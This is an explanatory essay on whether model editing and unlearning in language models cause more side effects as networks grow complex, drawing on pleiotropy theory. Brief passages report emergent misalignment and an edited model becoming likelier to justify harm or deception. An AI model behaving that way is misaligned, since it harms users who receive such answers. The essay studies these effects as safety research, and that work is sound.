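# Does Growing Network Complexity Make Targeted Behavioral Correction Harder?

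## What is a targeted correction, and what counts as a side effect?

A targeted correction is a change to a trained neural network meant to alter one behavior, fact or capability and leave the rest as it was. A side effect is any change in behavior outside that target. Developers often need such corrections because a language model gives an outdated answer, can provide too much information about pathogens, or complies with requests it should refuse, and training a replacement from scratch is too expensive. The question is whether these corrections get harder as networks grow more complex. Evolutionary biologists have studied a similar question in organisms, where one gene often affects several traits (pleiotropy), and some of their theory may carry over. But "harder" and "complex" each have several meanings, and a network can get worse by one measure while improving by another.

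### Weights, training and three ways to correct

A neural network passes data through layers of simple units, loosely inspired by the neurons of a brain. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how algorithms adjust these weights during training when the model makes mistakes. *Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) compares the weights to dials on a very big machine. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights. Researchers also call weights parameters, and a model's scale means its parameter count unless someone specifies training data or computing power instead.

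A language model's weights start at random values, so at first it produces gibberish. The training algorithm gives the model a stretch of text without its last word, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The algorithm then computes a loss, a number that is high when the true word got a low probability. For every weight, it works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. These slopes together form the gradient, which the algorithm uses to move all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This is gradient descent: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. Nobody decides which weights will store the capital of France, so there is no record of which ones to change if the model gets it wrong.

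The simplest way to correct a trained model is to fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images.

Model editing is narrower. Developers change a small set of weights to update a model's answer about one fact, such as the title of Beyoncé's latest album after she releases a new one. Many editing methods first locate the weights that seem to hold the fact and then rewrite only those. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) and its successor MEMIT, which handles many facts at once, work this way.

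Unlearning instead tries to remove knowledge from a model. Developers choose a forget set, the data whose influence they want to remove, and a retain set, the data on which they want to preserve performance. In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to make Meta's seven-billion-parameter model, Llama 2 7B, forget Harry Potter.

### One objective behind all three

Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, write editing and unlearning as a single optimization problem:

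$$\theta' = \arg\min_{\theta'} \; L_{\text{task}}(\theta'; Q^+) + \lambda_{\text{pres}}\, L_{\text{pres}}(\theta'; Q^-) + \lambda_{\text{reg}}\, R(\theta', \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the old set of weights and $\theta'$ is the new one. The first term is the loss on $Q^+$, a set of inputs whose answers should change, measured against the answers the developer wants. The second term penalizes differences between the old and new outputs on $Q^-$, a set of inputs whose answers should stay the same. The third term penalizes the size of the weight change itself, for example the sum of the squared differences between $\theta'$ and $\theta$. The two $\lambda$s set the strength of these penalties.

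Editing and unlearning then differ only in the answer the developer wants on $Q^+$. In an edit, that might be "Paris is the capital of Germany"; in unlearning, it is a neutral answer, as if the name of the country were blank. Ordinary fine-tuning fits too, with both penalties at or near zero, though in practice small steps and early stopping partly substitute for the third term. Gradient difference, a common unlearning method, keeps two of the terms. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes it as raising the loss on the forget set while keeping the loss on other data low, with one weight $\lambda$ to balance them. The formula sets no limit on the forget-set loss, and earlier researchers considered the method prone to wrecking the model altogether.

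The objective's weakness is that $Q^-$ is a finite list, while people can ask a language model practically anything. Only the third term protects behavior that is neither on the list nor close to something on it, and a small change in weights can still change behavior a lot. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, argue that even a slight edit can overwhelm the weakest signals inside a model.

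### How researchers score a correction

Ren and colleagues define the four standard measures for edits. Each is the share of test prompts that the edited model passes, and the measures differ in their prompts and in what counts as a pass. An edit might, for example, make the model answer that the capital of France is Lyon.

| Measure | Prompts | A pass | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The edited prompts themselves | The new answer | "The capital of France is" gives Lyon |
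| Generalization | Paraphrases of them | The new answer | "Name France's capital city" gives Lyon |
| Locality | Unrelated questions | The same answer as before the edit | "Who wrote Hamlet?" gives whatever it gave before |
| Portability | Questions that follow from the edit | The answer that the new fact implies | "Is the Eiffel Tower in France's capital?" gives no |

Locality measures side effects by comparing the model's answers with its answers before the edit, not with correct answers as the other three measures do. An unrelated answer that changes from wrong to right therefore counts against the edit. Researchers who study unlearning also score the intended change and its side effects separately. In TOFU, a standard unlearning benchmark, the two scores are forget quality (whether the knowledge is gone) and model utility (whether the model's other abilities remain). *Unlearning in LLMs*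 (2026), a survey, treats the trade-off between them as the central one in the field.

Portability is in the list because some further changes should happen. If Lionel Messi changes teams, his league and country of residence may change too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) defines an edit's ripple effect as the full set of facts that must change with it, and measures the edit's severity by the size of that set. Moving Rome to France is a severe edit because facts about the Colosseum and the local language must also change, while giving the musician Prince another sibling is a mild one. Editing methods handle these consequences poorly. When *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the portability score, a method could stand out with accuracy a little over 50 percent.

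So a side effect is a change that is neither the edit itself nor one of its proper consequences, and it is hard to decide which consequences are proper. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, give the example of editing a model so that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. The edit doesn't settle whether both are now American, Canadian or something else, so nobody can score the model's answer about Obama's nationality. For an edit such as "the moon is made of cheese", they doubt that anyone could even begin to list the consequences. This problem affects comparisons between models of different sizes. A larger model presumably stores more facts about France, so a correct edit should change more of its answers, and a raw count of changed answers would wrongly include those as damage.

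### Three senses of "harder", three of "complexity"

A correction can be harder in the sense that it has wider side effects, changing more unrelated behaviors or changing them by a larger amount. Most concerns about large networks are about this kind of difficulty.

A correction can also take more effort, such as more training steps, more data or more trial and error with settings. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) tested an unlearning method called RMU (representation misdirection, which pushes the model's internal activity on forget-set text toward a random direction) on two small language models. On Qwen3-0.6B, the method met a fixed standard for forgetting and damage only after Kaleem increased the number of steps from 600 to 1,500. On GPT-2 Small, three configurations barely reduced the model's accuracy on the forget set before its general language ability fell below the standard.

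A correction can also be less complete or less lasting. Kaleem taught models the birth cities of invented people, made them unlearn 48 of those people, and compared them with models that had never been taught about the 48. With one method, negative preference optimization (NPO), the unlearning seemed complete on Qwen3. The models no longer gave the cities, and simple classifiers trained on their internal activity found hardly more trace of them than in a never-taught model. But when Kaleem retrained the models on half of the forgotten people and tested them on the other half, accuracy rose enough to show that something had survived that neither the answers nor the classifiers had revealed. On a scale where 0 percent is the gain in accuracy of a never-taught model and 100 percent is that of a model that had never unlearned anything, the gain was 70 to 84 percent.

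These senses can conflict. A light correction that hides an answer but leaves the knowledge in place may take little effort and have few side effects, yet be undone by a little further training. A finding that large models are "easier to correct" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which sense of "easier" the researchers measured.

"Complexity" can likewise mean three things. The easiest to measure is the number of parameters. The second is the number of distinct behaviors a model has, which is closest to the biologists' count of an organism's traits, but there is no agreed way to count behaviors. The third is how far behaviors share parts, so that changing one weight affects several of them. This is the network's version of pleiotropy. When two kinds of knowledge share parts, researchers call them entangled. A network is modular when effects are strong within its parts and weak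 between them.

A network's size does not determine how many behaviors it has or how much those behaviors share parts of the network. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six models with the same 254 million parameters in which biology is entangled with other subjects to different degrees. A bigger network has more room to keep behaviors apart but also more behaviors to fit in, so one could argue for either more sharing or less. Developers tend to publish model families in several sizes, so parameter count is convenient to vary, but the number of behaviors and the amount of sharing probably vary with it and go unmeasured.

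### Comparing models at equal success

Even with the terms defined, it is easy to compare two models incorrectly. For example, a small and a large model might both answer 80 percent of the forget-set questions correctly before a researcher runs the same unlearning method on each.

| Model | Training steps | Forget-set accuracy afterwards | Points lost on unrelated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 200 | 50% | 2 |
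| Large | 200 | 20% | 6 |
| Small | 500 | 20% | 9 |

After 200 steps, the large model has lost three times as much unrelated ability as the small model, which makes it look fragile, but it has also forgotten twice as much of what it was meant to forget. When the researcher trains the small model until it is also down to 20 percent on the target, the small model has lost 9 points of unrelated ability and the large model 6, so the ranking flips. With other numbers, the ranking could have held. The first two rows aren't enough to distinguish these cases, because side effects grow as a correction takes hold, and a correction that does nothing has no side effects.

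One of two ways around this is to compare the damage at a fixed level of success. Wybitul and colleagues compare their six models at the point where each one's loss on biology has risen by 0.4 from its starting value, because the starting losses differed. Kaleem requires forget-set accuracy of at most 15 percent, retain-set accuracy of at least 80 percent of its old value, and perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text) no more than 20 percent above its old value. Some combinations of method and model never meet all three conditions. Gradient difference brought Qwen3's forget-set accuracy down to 8 percent, but by then perplexity had risen 40 percent. This makes it harder to plot damage against model size, since leaving out such cases would make the method look better than it is.

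The other way is to hold the damage constant and compare the success. Wang and colleagues blend the weights from before and after unlearning until all the models perform equally well on the data they should keep, then measure how much each has forgotten. In the raw results, gradient ascent, which drives up the loss on the forget set, removed more knowledge and NPO preserved more, so neither was clearly better. After the adjustment, NPO performed better.

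Both fixes depend on the score used for forgetting. Kaleem froze the lower layers of some models during unlearning, so that the knowledge had to remain. On the test questions, these models were almost indistinguishable from models that had never learned the facts, so two models can have the same accuracy and still differ a good deal in what they have forgotten.

### Side effects that nobody thought to test

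Like $Q^-$, locality scores and retain sets cover only what somebody thought to include. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) tested five pairings of model and editing method with 1,000 edits each. In three of them, the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell to the level of guessing, while edit success stayed at 100 percent and locality scores showed no damage. Adding MMLU to the test suite would catch that drop but miss another change that Anand found. A cautiously tuned method left the MMLU score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct unchanged to four decimal places. Anand also measured how strongly the model preferred its own remembered answer to one in a document it was given, using facts that no edit had touched. The spread of that preference from fact to fact shrank by 36 percent, which Anand interprets as a loss of the ability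 to judge which documents to believe.

A test's format can also hide side effects. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, made ten ROME edits to Llama 3 8B. The model's answers to yes-or-no questions about its attitudes hardly changed. They then had the original and edited models write free-form answers to the same prompts, asked a language model to propose differences, and kept those that let a second model identify which version had written a fresh set of answers with better-than-chance accuracy. The edited model repeatedly brought up Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. One of the ten edits had involved Tirana, the Albanian capital. The edited model was also more likely to justify harm or deception. The same procedure found only mild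 damage in the Llama 2 model that had unlearned Harry Potter, mostly vaguer and less accurate completions of sentences about people and other named things.

Comparing answers still requires prompts that bring the change out. *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, MNEME, that instead compares the model's internal activity before and after the change. Single neurons are hard to interpret because a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap (superposition), so one neuron responds to several unrelated things. MNEME therefore uses an auxiliary network, called a cross-coder, which learns to describe one layer's activity in both versions of the model with a shared dictionary of roughly 100,000 features, only about a hundred of them active at a time. The activity comes from running about 200 million tokens (words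 or pieces of words) of general text, none of it from the fine-tuning data, through both versions. The method then estimates how strongly each feature figures in each version, which shows whether the change amplified it, weakened it or left it unchanged. Finally, a language model reads the passages that activate a feature most and writes a short description, which becomes a subject label such as "religion".

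Kassem and colleagues tested this on three models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge about weapons. The labels matched the MMLU subjects where performance had actually fallen with 92 to 98 percent accuracy, against 47 percent for random choice. They attributed the lowest figure, from the largest model, to greater entanglement, but the models had 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters and the 7-billion one scored best, so there is no trend with size to explain. A harder case was emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code starts giving harmful answers on unrelated topics. MNEME reached 68 percent there, compared with 28 percent for GPT-4o when it was asked to guess the side effects from the subject of the fine-tuning alone. In a third case, where fine-tuning on harmless instruction data weakened a model's safety behavior, GPT-4o's guesses scored slightly higher than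 MNEME, 94 percent to 93.

So the method seems most useful where intuition fails. In all three cases, though, it was checked against side effects that researchers already knew how to test for, and it is still unknown whether MNEME can find ones that nobody has suspected. Its results are also correlations, so a feature that differs between two models may not have been caused by the correction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, raises this problem for the whole family of methods and also questions whether such dictionaries describe a network's activity faithfully. Kassem and colleagues concede that narrow fine-tuning, the kind closest to a targeted correction, remains difficult for their approach. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) presents a later version of the technique built for that case.

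## Does biology show that complex organisms are harder to improve?

In theory, complex organisms are much harder to improve, but the evidence that this happens in nature is much weaker. A mutation, like a change to a network's weights, can alter several traits at once (pleiotropy). In the standard model of adaptation, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930, a random mutation is less likely to help an organism that has more traits to get right. In 2000 the geneticist H. Allen Orr calculated that, as the number of traits grows, the speed of adaptation in that model falls even more steeply than the chance of a helpful mutation. He named this the cost of complexity. Fisher and Orr assumed that every mutation affects every trait, and much of the later debate is about how far that assumption holds.

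### One gene, several traits

Pleiotropy often links traits that seem unrelated. Mutations that cause cystic fibrosis, mainly a lung disease, also make men infertile. In the 1860s, Gregor Mendel noticed that pea plants with brown seed coats also had violet flowers and spots where the leaves join the stem, and he attributed all three traits to a single hereditary factor. *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy* (Zhang, 2023) gives two reasons why biologists expect pleiotropy to be common. Any organism has far more traits than genes, so some genes must affect several traits, and the parts of an organism interact so much that a mutation is unlikely to affect only one of them.

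When a mutation has several effects, they can be separate or one can lead to another. Biologists call the first case horizontal pleiotropy. For example, mutations that cut short the human gene CryAB cause both cataracts and a disease of the heart muscle, because the gene is active in the eye and the heart and has apparently unrelated functions in each. In vertical pleiotropy, each effect causes the next. The sickle-cell mutation makes hemoglobin clump together when it gives up its oxygen. The clumps bend red blood cells into sickle shapes, and these cells block small blood vessels, which leaves the tissues beyond them short of oxygen.

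Suppose a mutation raises blood pressure and shortens life. To tell the two kinds of pleiotropy apart, researchers can compare people with and without the mutation who have the same blood pressure. If the difference in lifespan disappears, the pleiotropy is vertical, and a drug that lowers blood pressure should restore the lost years. If the difference stays the same, the pleiotropy is horizontal, and the drug won't help with lifespan. If the difference shrinks but doesn't disappear, that points to a mixture. Both kinds are common, at least in yeast. *Extent and context dependence of pleiotropy revealed by high-throughput single-cell phenotyping* reports thousands of pairwise correlations between traits, measured across hundreds of thousands of cells, with ample evidence of each kind.

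Pleiotropic genes also differ in whether their product has several molecular functions (type I) or one function that the cell uses in several processes (type II). Serum albumin, a blood protein, is an example of type I because it carries fatty acids and also takes part in the oxidation of nitric oxide. The yeast gene HIS7 is an example of type II. It makes an enzyme with a single catalytic activity, which the cell uses to make both the amino acid histidine and the purines that go into DNA. Most pleiotropy seems to be type II. He and Zhang found in 2006 that more pleiotropic yeast genes had about as many molecular functions as other genes but took part in more biological processes.

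Computer simulations of metabolism support the same conclusion. In *E. coli*, the product of the gene purB catalyzes two reactions. Disabling both reduces production of 18 of the components the cell needs to grow, while disabling only one affects 16 components and disabling only the other affects 10, according to *Alleles of a gene differ in pleiotropy*. Most of this gene's pleiotropy therefore comes from the many uses of a single reaction.

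This slows adaptation only because some mutations improve one trait and worsen another, which is called antagonistic pleiotropy. For example, a mutation might bring an animal to sexual maturity sooner but leave it with fewer offspring.

### Fisher's geometric model

Fisher represented an organism as a point in a space with $n$ dimensions, one for each trait. One point in the space, the optimum, has the best value of every trait. An organism's fitness, meaning its expected success at surviving and reproducing, decreases as its distance $z$ from the optimum increases.

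A mutation moves the organism a distance $r$ in a random direction. Let $\theta$ be the angle between that direction and the straight line to the optimum. By the law of cosines, the new distance $z'$ satisfies

$$z'^2 = z^2 + r^2 - 2zr\cos\theta$$

The mutation helps if $z'$ is smaller than $z$, which requires $\cos\theta > r/2z$. A mutation that points only slightly toward the optimum can fail to help, because the sideways part of the step takes the organism away from the optimum and the forward part may be too small to make up for it.

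What remains is to find how often a random direction is good enough. With one trait there are only two directions, and half of all mutations help as long as they don't overshoot too far. With three traits, Fisher's formula gives a chance of $\frac{1}{2}(1 - r/2z)$. With many traits, $\cos\theta$ approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$, because a random direction in a space of many dimensions is almost at right angles to any line one picks beforehand. The chance that a mutation helps is then

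$$P \approx 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{r\sqrt{n}}{2z}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose the organism is 100 units from the optimum and the mutation moves it 20 units, so that $r/z = 0.2$. The sideways movement costs about 2 units ($r^2/2z$) however many traits there are. The movement along the direct line is forward or backward with equal chance, and its typical size is $20/\sqrt{n}$ units. With 4 traits that is 10 units, which dwarfs the cost, so about 42 percent of mutations help. With 100 traits it is only 2 units. A mutation must then do better than one standard deviation above average just to break even, and about 16 percent do. With 400 traits it is 1 unit, the threshold is two standard deviations, and about 2 percent of mutations help. (The normal approximation is good from about ten traits up. The exact chance with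 4 traits is nearer 44 percent.)

The chance of improvement also depends on the mutation's size, $r$. It approaches one half as $r$ shrinks toward zero, for any number of traits, and it is zero when $r$ is larger than $2z$. A complex organism could therefore keep its chance of improvement near one half by evolving through very small mutations, though this may not avoid the problem.

### Orr's cost of complexity

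Chance usually eliminates small mutations, even helpful ones. A new mutation starts in a single individual and will probably disappear within a few generations because its carriers happen to leave few descendants. A helpful mutation's chance of spreading through the whole population is roughly $2s$, where $s$ is the fitness advantage it gives. Orr combined this standard result with Fisher's geometry. *Fisher’s geometric model and the cost of complexity* (2021), a set of reading-group notes on Orr's paper, goes through the derivation.

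The population's expected progress per mutation is the product of three quantities: the chance that the mutation helps, the chance that a helpful mutation spreads, and the distance that a mutation which spreads moves the population toward the optimum. The advantage $s$ is itself roughly proportional to the distance gained. A mutation that gains little therefore counts against the population twice, since it rarely spreads and achieves little when it does. The typical gain along the direct line is proportional to $r/\sqrt{n}$, and because it enters twice, the speed contains its square, $r^2/n$:

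$$-\frac{dz}{dt} \approx \frac{2r^2}{n}\, M(x)\, z, \qquad x = \frac{r\sqrt{n}}{2z}$$

Time $t$ here counts mutations. $M(x)$ is the average of $(y-x)^2$ over a standard normal variable $y$, with every $y$ below $x$ counted as zero. It starts at one half when $x$ is zero and falls quickly as $x$ grows. The number of traits thus slows adaptation both through the division by $n$ and through $M$. For the same mutations as before, with $r/z = 0.2$, the formula gives:

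| Traits | Chance that a mutation helps | Speed of adaptation (100 traits = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.42 | about 120 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Between 100 and 400 traits, the chance of a helpful mutation falls sevenfold and the speed of adaptation about fiftyfold.

Changing the size of the mutations reduces the slowdown from extra traits but doesn't remove it. For any number of traits $n$, adaptation is fastest at some intermediate mutation size, because smaller mutations tend to get lost and larger ones tend to do harm. This best size is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Substituting it into the formula gives a maximum rate of adaptation proportional to $1/n^2$, so an organism with four times as many traits adapts sixteen times more slowly even if all its mutations are the best size.

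Orr derived this result from a greatly simplified model. Each mutation either spreads or dies out before the next one appears, harmful mutations never spread, and the optimum doesn't move. Each mutation also changes all $n$ traits, and its total size doesn't depend on $n$. In *Modularity and the Cost of Complexity*, Welch and Waxman (2003) were surprised enough by the result to test what happens when these conditions change. They also noted that there was little evidence on whether the cost exists in nature.

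It is also unclear what $n$ would be for a real animal. Paaby and Rockman (2013), in *The many faces of pleiotropy*, point out that the dimensions in Fisher's model are independent components of fitness, and that ordinary traits such as leg length don't correspond to them in any simple way. Estimates from data put the number of dimensions at around two for worms, flies and cows. These animals have many more traits than that, but if selection acts on only a few combinations of them, the relevant $n$ could be small enough that complexity would hardly hinder adaptation.

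More recent work on yeast fits this view. *Genotype-fitness mapping of adaptive mutants reveals shifting low-dimensional structure across divergent environments* reports that mutations which had helped yeast in one environment did not show many more independent effects on fitness in very different ones. A model with few dimensions described the mutants' fitness in every set of conditions. But these mutations had already succeeded, and a random mutation might have effects in more dimensions.

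### How many traits does a mutation affect?

Fisher and Orr had almost no data on whether every mutation affects every trait. Since about 2005, biologists have been able to measure the effects of thousands of genes. One approach is to delete or switch off genes one at a time and see which traits change. The other is to start from natural or bred variation and look for the stretches of the genome where differences go along with differences in a trait. The second approach can overcount, since two neighboring genes with one effect each may look like a single gene with two. Zhang collects the main surveys of both kinds:

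| Organism | Method | Traits examined | Median number affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast | Gene deletion | 279 features of cell shape | 7 (2%) |
| Yeast | Gene deletion | Growth in 22 environments | 2 (9%) |
| Yeast | Database of known gene functions | 120 physiological functions | 1 (1%) |
| Nematode worm | Switching genes off | 44 features of the early embryo | 4 (9%) |
| Mouse | Gene deletion | 308 traits of form and physiology | 6 (2%) |
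| Mouse | Mapping of variation | 70 skeletal traits | 6 (8.6%) |
| Stickleback | Mapping of variation | 54 traits of body shape | 1 (1.9%) |
| *Arabidopsis* (a small plant) | Mapping of variation | 144 traits | 1 (0.7%) |
| Human | Mapping of variation | 558 diseases and other traits | 5 (0.9%) |

The first five rows come from a 2010 analysis by Wang, Liao and Zhang. In every survey, the distribution is roughly L-shaped, with most genes affecting a few traits and a few genes affecting many. The two most pleiotropic human genes each affect 123 of the 558 traits. The links between genes and traits also cluster into modules much more than expected by chance.

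These figures appear to contradict the assumption that every mutation affects every trait, but they don't eliminate the cost of complexity. If a mutation affects 5 percent of an organism's traits whatever their number, it affects 5 traits out of 100 and 50 out of 1,000. Zhang notes that under Orr's formula the more complex organism is still at a disadvantage, though a smaller one.

The figures are also probably too low, because a survey can count only the effects it detects. In Zhang's example, a 1 percent change in a trait alters fitness by 0.1 percent, and the species has an effective population of a million. Natural selection then outweighs chance when a mutation changes fitness by more than one part in a million, which corresponds to a 0.001 percent change in the trait. Hardly any laboratory method can detect so small a change, so mutations may have many effects that matter in evolution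 but that no survey has recorded.

*On the pleiotropic structure of the genotype-phenotype map* (2012) takes this objection further with models in which every gene affects every trait by varying amounts. Counting only the statistically significant effects in these models, as the surveys do, gave results similar to the experimental ones, including some apparent modularity. The number of traits a gene seems to affect therefore depends heavily on the threshold for significance.

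Wang, Liao and Zhang's own yeast data are at least compatible with such models. For most deletions, the effects on the 279 cell traits followed a roughly normal distribution centered near zero. The deletions differed mainly in the width of this distribution, and those with wider distributions had a larger number of statistically significant effects. The pattern is roughly what would result if each deletion shifted every trait slightly and the significance test detected only the largest shifts.

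The yeast surveys excluded 1,105 genes whose deletion kills the cell. Paaby and Rockman argue that such a deletion affects every trait. When they add these genes, the L-shaped distribution becomes U-shaped, with a second peak at maximum pleiotropy. Their argument seems right for deletions but less applicable to milder mutations in the same genes, which may affect only some of what each gene does. Paaby and Rockman acknowledge that nobody had the data on those. They also found an odd scoring rule in the study of yeast growth across environments. It counted only differences from growth in normal conditions, so a mutant that grew slowly everywhere scored zero for pleiotropy.

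Zhang responds to the doubts about detection by arguing that universal pleiotropy can't be a scientific hypothesis, because its defenders can always blame a missing effect on weak statistics. This objection is fair against the strictest version, in which every mutation affects every trait at least infinitesimally. Paaby and Rockman agree that this version can't be tested and add that it could be true but inconsequential. They consider testable a weaker version in which each mutation can affect any trait, with effect sizes drawn from a distribution that includes zero.

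The cost of complexity depends less on whether a mutation's effect on any trait is exactly zero than on how its total effect is divided among the traits. A deletion that shifts seven traits a lot and 272 imperceptibly will behave much like one that shifts only seven, unless the small effects add up to something substantial, which the surveys so far can't rule out.

A gene's pleiotropy also depends partly on the rest of the genome. *Most Pleiotropic Effects of Gene Knockouts Are Evolutionarily Transient in Yeasts* reports the deletion of the same 100 genes in two strains of one yeast species. These genes make transcription factors, proteins that control the activity of other genes. About 85 percent of the effects on other genes' activity were not conserved between the strains. The conserved effects tended to relate to the deleted gene's normal function, while the rest looked more like ad hoc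 reactions.

### When wider effects speed adaptation up

Orr assumed that a mutation's total size is the same however many traits it affects, so an effect that spreads over more traits is weaker on each. Biologists have since tested this by fitting the relation

$$T = a\,n^b$$

where $n$ now stands for the number of traits that a mutation affects, $T$ is the total size of its effects, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. $T$ is a distance in trait space, like Fisher's $r$, so the typical effect on a single trait is $T/\sqrt{n}$. Orr's assumption corresponds to $b = 0$. If $b = 0.5$, the effect on each trait is the same however many traits the mutation affects. If $b$ is larger than 0.5, mutations that affect more traits also affect each one more strongly.

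The measured values of $b$ are above 0.5. According to Zhang, $b$ is about 0.60 for cell shape in yeast and 0.72 for a set of ecological traits in *Arabidopsis*, and studies of mouse skeletons and human genetics show the same tendency. With the yeast value, a mutation that affects ten times as many traits has a total effect four times as large, and its effect on each trait is about a quarter stronger.

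The consequences for adaptation become clear when $T$ replaces $r$ in Orr's formula:

$$\text{speed} \;\propto\; n^{2b-1}\, M\!\left(\frac{a\,n^{b+1/2}}{2z}\right)$$

The second factor always falls as $n$ rises, because mutations that affect more traits or have larger effects are more likely to do harm. The first factor falls with $n$ when $b$ is 0, stays constant when $b$ is 0.5, and rises when $b$ is above 0.5. It rises because a helpful mutation with a larger effect brings more progress and is more likely to spread. When $b$ is above 0.5, the rise in the first factor outweighs the fall in the second at low $n$, but the fall outweighs the rise at high $n$, so adaptation is fastest at an intermediate $n$.

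As an illustration, take a mutation that shifts a single trait by 2 percent of the distance to the optimum ($a/z = 0.02$). The formula gives these approximate speeds, relative to the speed with one affected trait:

| Exponent $b$ | 1 trait | 9 traits | 100 traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Orr's assumption) | 1 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 (near the yeast value) | 1 | 1.31 | 0.09 |

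Under Orr's assumption, a mutation that affects nine traits contributes about a ninth as much to adaptation as one that affects a single trait. With an exponent close to the measured one, it contributes nearly a third more than the single-trait mutation. But at 100 traits, adaptation is slow in every row, and the highest exponent gives a lower speed than an exponent of 0.5 because the mutations have become too large. The measured exponents therefore remove the penalty for moderate pleiotropy, but a heavy penalty remains for extreme pleiotropy.

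This has some direct support. Frachon and colleagues found in 2017 that, in *Arabidopsis*, the genetic variants with intermediate pleiotropy showed the strongest signs of recent positive selection. Zhang finds it intriguing that the best level of pleiotropy is highest when $b$ is between 0.56 and 0.79, a range that includes both measured values.

However, the exponent is open to the same doubt as the trait counts. Suppose every deletion shifted every trait, and deletions differed only in overall strength. Stronger deletions would push more traits past the threshold for significance, so researchers would record a larger $n$ whenever $T$ was larger, even though the true number of affected traits was constant. This would produce the pattern in the yeast data, where deletions with a wider spread of effects had a larger number of significant effects. It could therefore have inflated the measured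 exponents, though it doesn't follow that they are an artifact. Inflation would matter because the case for an advantage of intermediate pleiotropy depends on the true value of $b$ being above 0.5.

### Moving targets and comparisons between species

Fisher and Orr both assumed a fixed optimum, but in nature the optimum often moves, for example as the climate warms. Matuszewski, Hermisson and Kopp (2014), in *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum*, used equations and simulated populations of 1,000 individuals to study a population following an optimum that moves steadily in one direction.

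More complex organisms adapt in smaller steps when the optimum is fixed, but they took larger steps when it moved. The same shortage of helpful mutations explains both results. A complex organism waits longer for a helpful mutation, and meanwhile the optimum moves farther away, so even a large mutation with bad side effects can be an improvement by the time it appears. Matuszewski and colleagues treat this as another aspect of the cost of complexity and see no contradiction with Orr. The larger steps don't make up for the wait, since simulated populations with more traits went extinct sooner and tolerated only a slower rate of change. Part of the contrast with Orr may also come from a different assumption about mutations, since Matuszewski and colleagues kept the effect on each trait constant (the case $b = 0.5$), while Orr kept the total effect constant.

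In their simulations, the first mutation to spread carried the population toward the optimum but had side effects, pushing other traits away from their best values. Later mutations often repaired that damage instead of bringing further progress, and some of the repairs even moved the population opposite to the direction the optimum was moving. This happened more as the number of traits grew.

All of this is theory. The most direct test for a cost of complexity is to compare simple and complex species. In *Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects*, Yıldırım and James (2026) did this with the genomes of wild yeast, fruit flies and house mice. They used the genetic variation within each population to estimate how harmful or helpful new mutations are. They then combined these estimates with genetic differences from related species to estimate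 how fast helpful mutations had accumulated.

Most of the model's predictions failed in comparisons between species. Biologists usually assume that complexity increases from yeast to fly to mouse. Under that assumption, the model predicts that the average harm done by a mutation should be greatest in mice, but it was greatest in flies. The model also predicts that the share of helpful mutations should fall from yeast to fly to mouse, but yeast and mice had similar shares and flies had the lowest.

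This last prediction was doubtful from the start because more complex species tend to have smaller populations. In a small population, more slightly harmful mutations spread by chance, which leaves the species farther from its optimum. In Fisher's formula, a larger distance $z$ to the optimum makes a random mutation more likely to help, which counteracts the effect of a larger $n$.

The rate of adaptation did fit the theory, since it was higher in yeast than in flies or mice. But this compares only three species, and their population sizes run in the same order. Yıldırım and James put the effective population at about 9.4 million for the yeast, 1.4 million for the flies and 0.6 million for the mice. A larger population produces more mutations and loses fewer of the helpful ones to chance, so yeast might well adapt faster even if complexity did not slow adaptation.

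The model's predictions fit better when genes were compared within each genome. Yıldırım and James used machine learning to estimate each gene's constraint, meaning how strongly selection acts against changes in it, from features such as the gene's activity and the number of other proteins its product interacts with. Earlier studies had linked high activity and many interactions to pleiotropy, or effects on multiple traits, so strongly constrained genes probably affect more traits. Mutations in these genes were more harmful on average and varied less in how harmful they were, as the theory predicts for greater complexity, and the most constrained genes showed no helpful mutations.

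When Yıldırım and James divided the genes into 10 or 15 groups, however, adaptation was fastest at intermediate constraint in all three species. This resembles the peak that Wang, Liao and Zhang derived from the effect-size exponent. With only four groups, the pattern was inconsistent. Constraint is an indirect measure of pleiotropy, since a gene with only one essential function can also be strongly constrained.

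## How does modularity make a system easier to change?

Modularity makes a system easier to change by confining most of a change's side effects to one part. How much this helps depends on which parts need changing. In Fisher's model, modules can speed up adaptation considerably when one part of an organism is badly adapted and the rest is fine, but they may make no difference or even slow it when every part is slightly off. Simulated networks with modules have adapted to new tasks much faster than networks without them, but the new tasks suited the modules and the networks were tiny.

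### Why some random changes are improvements

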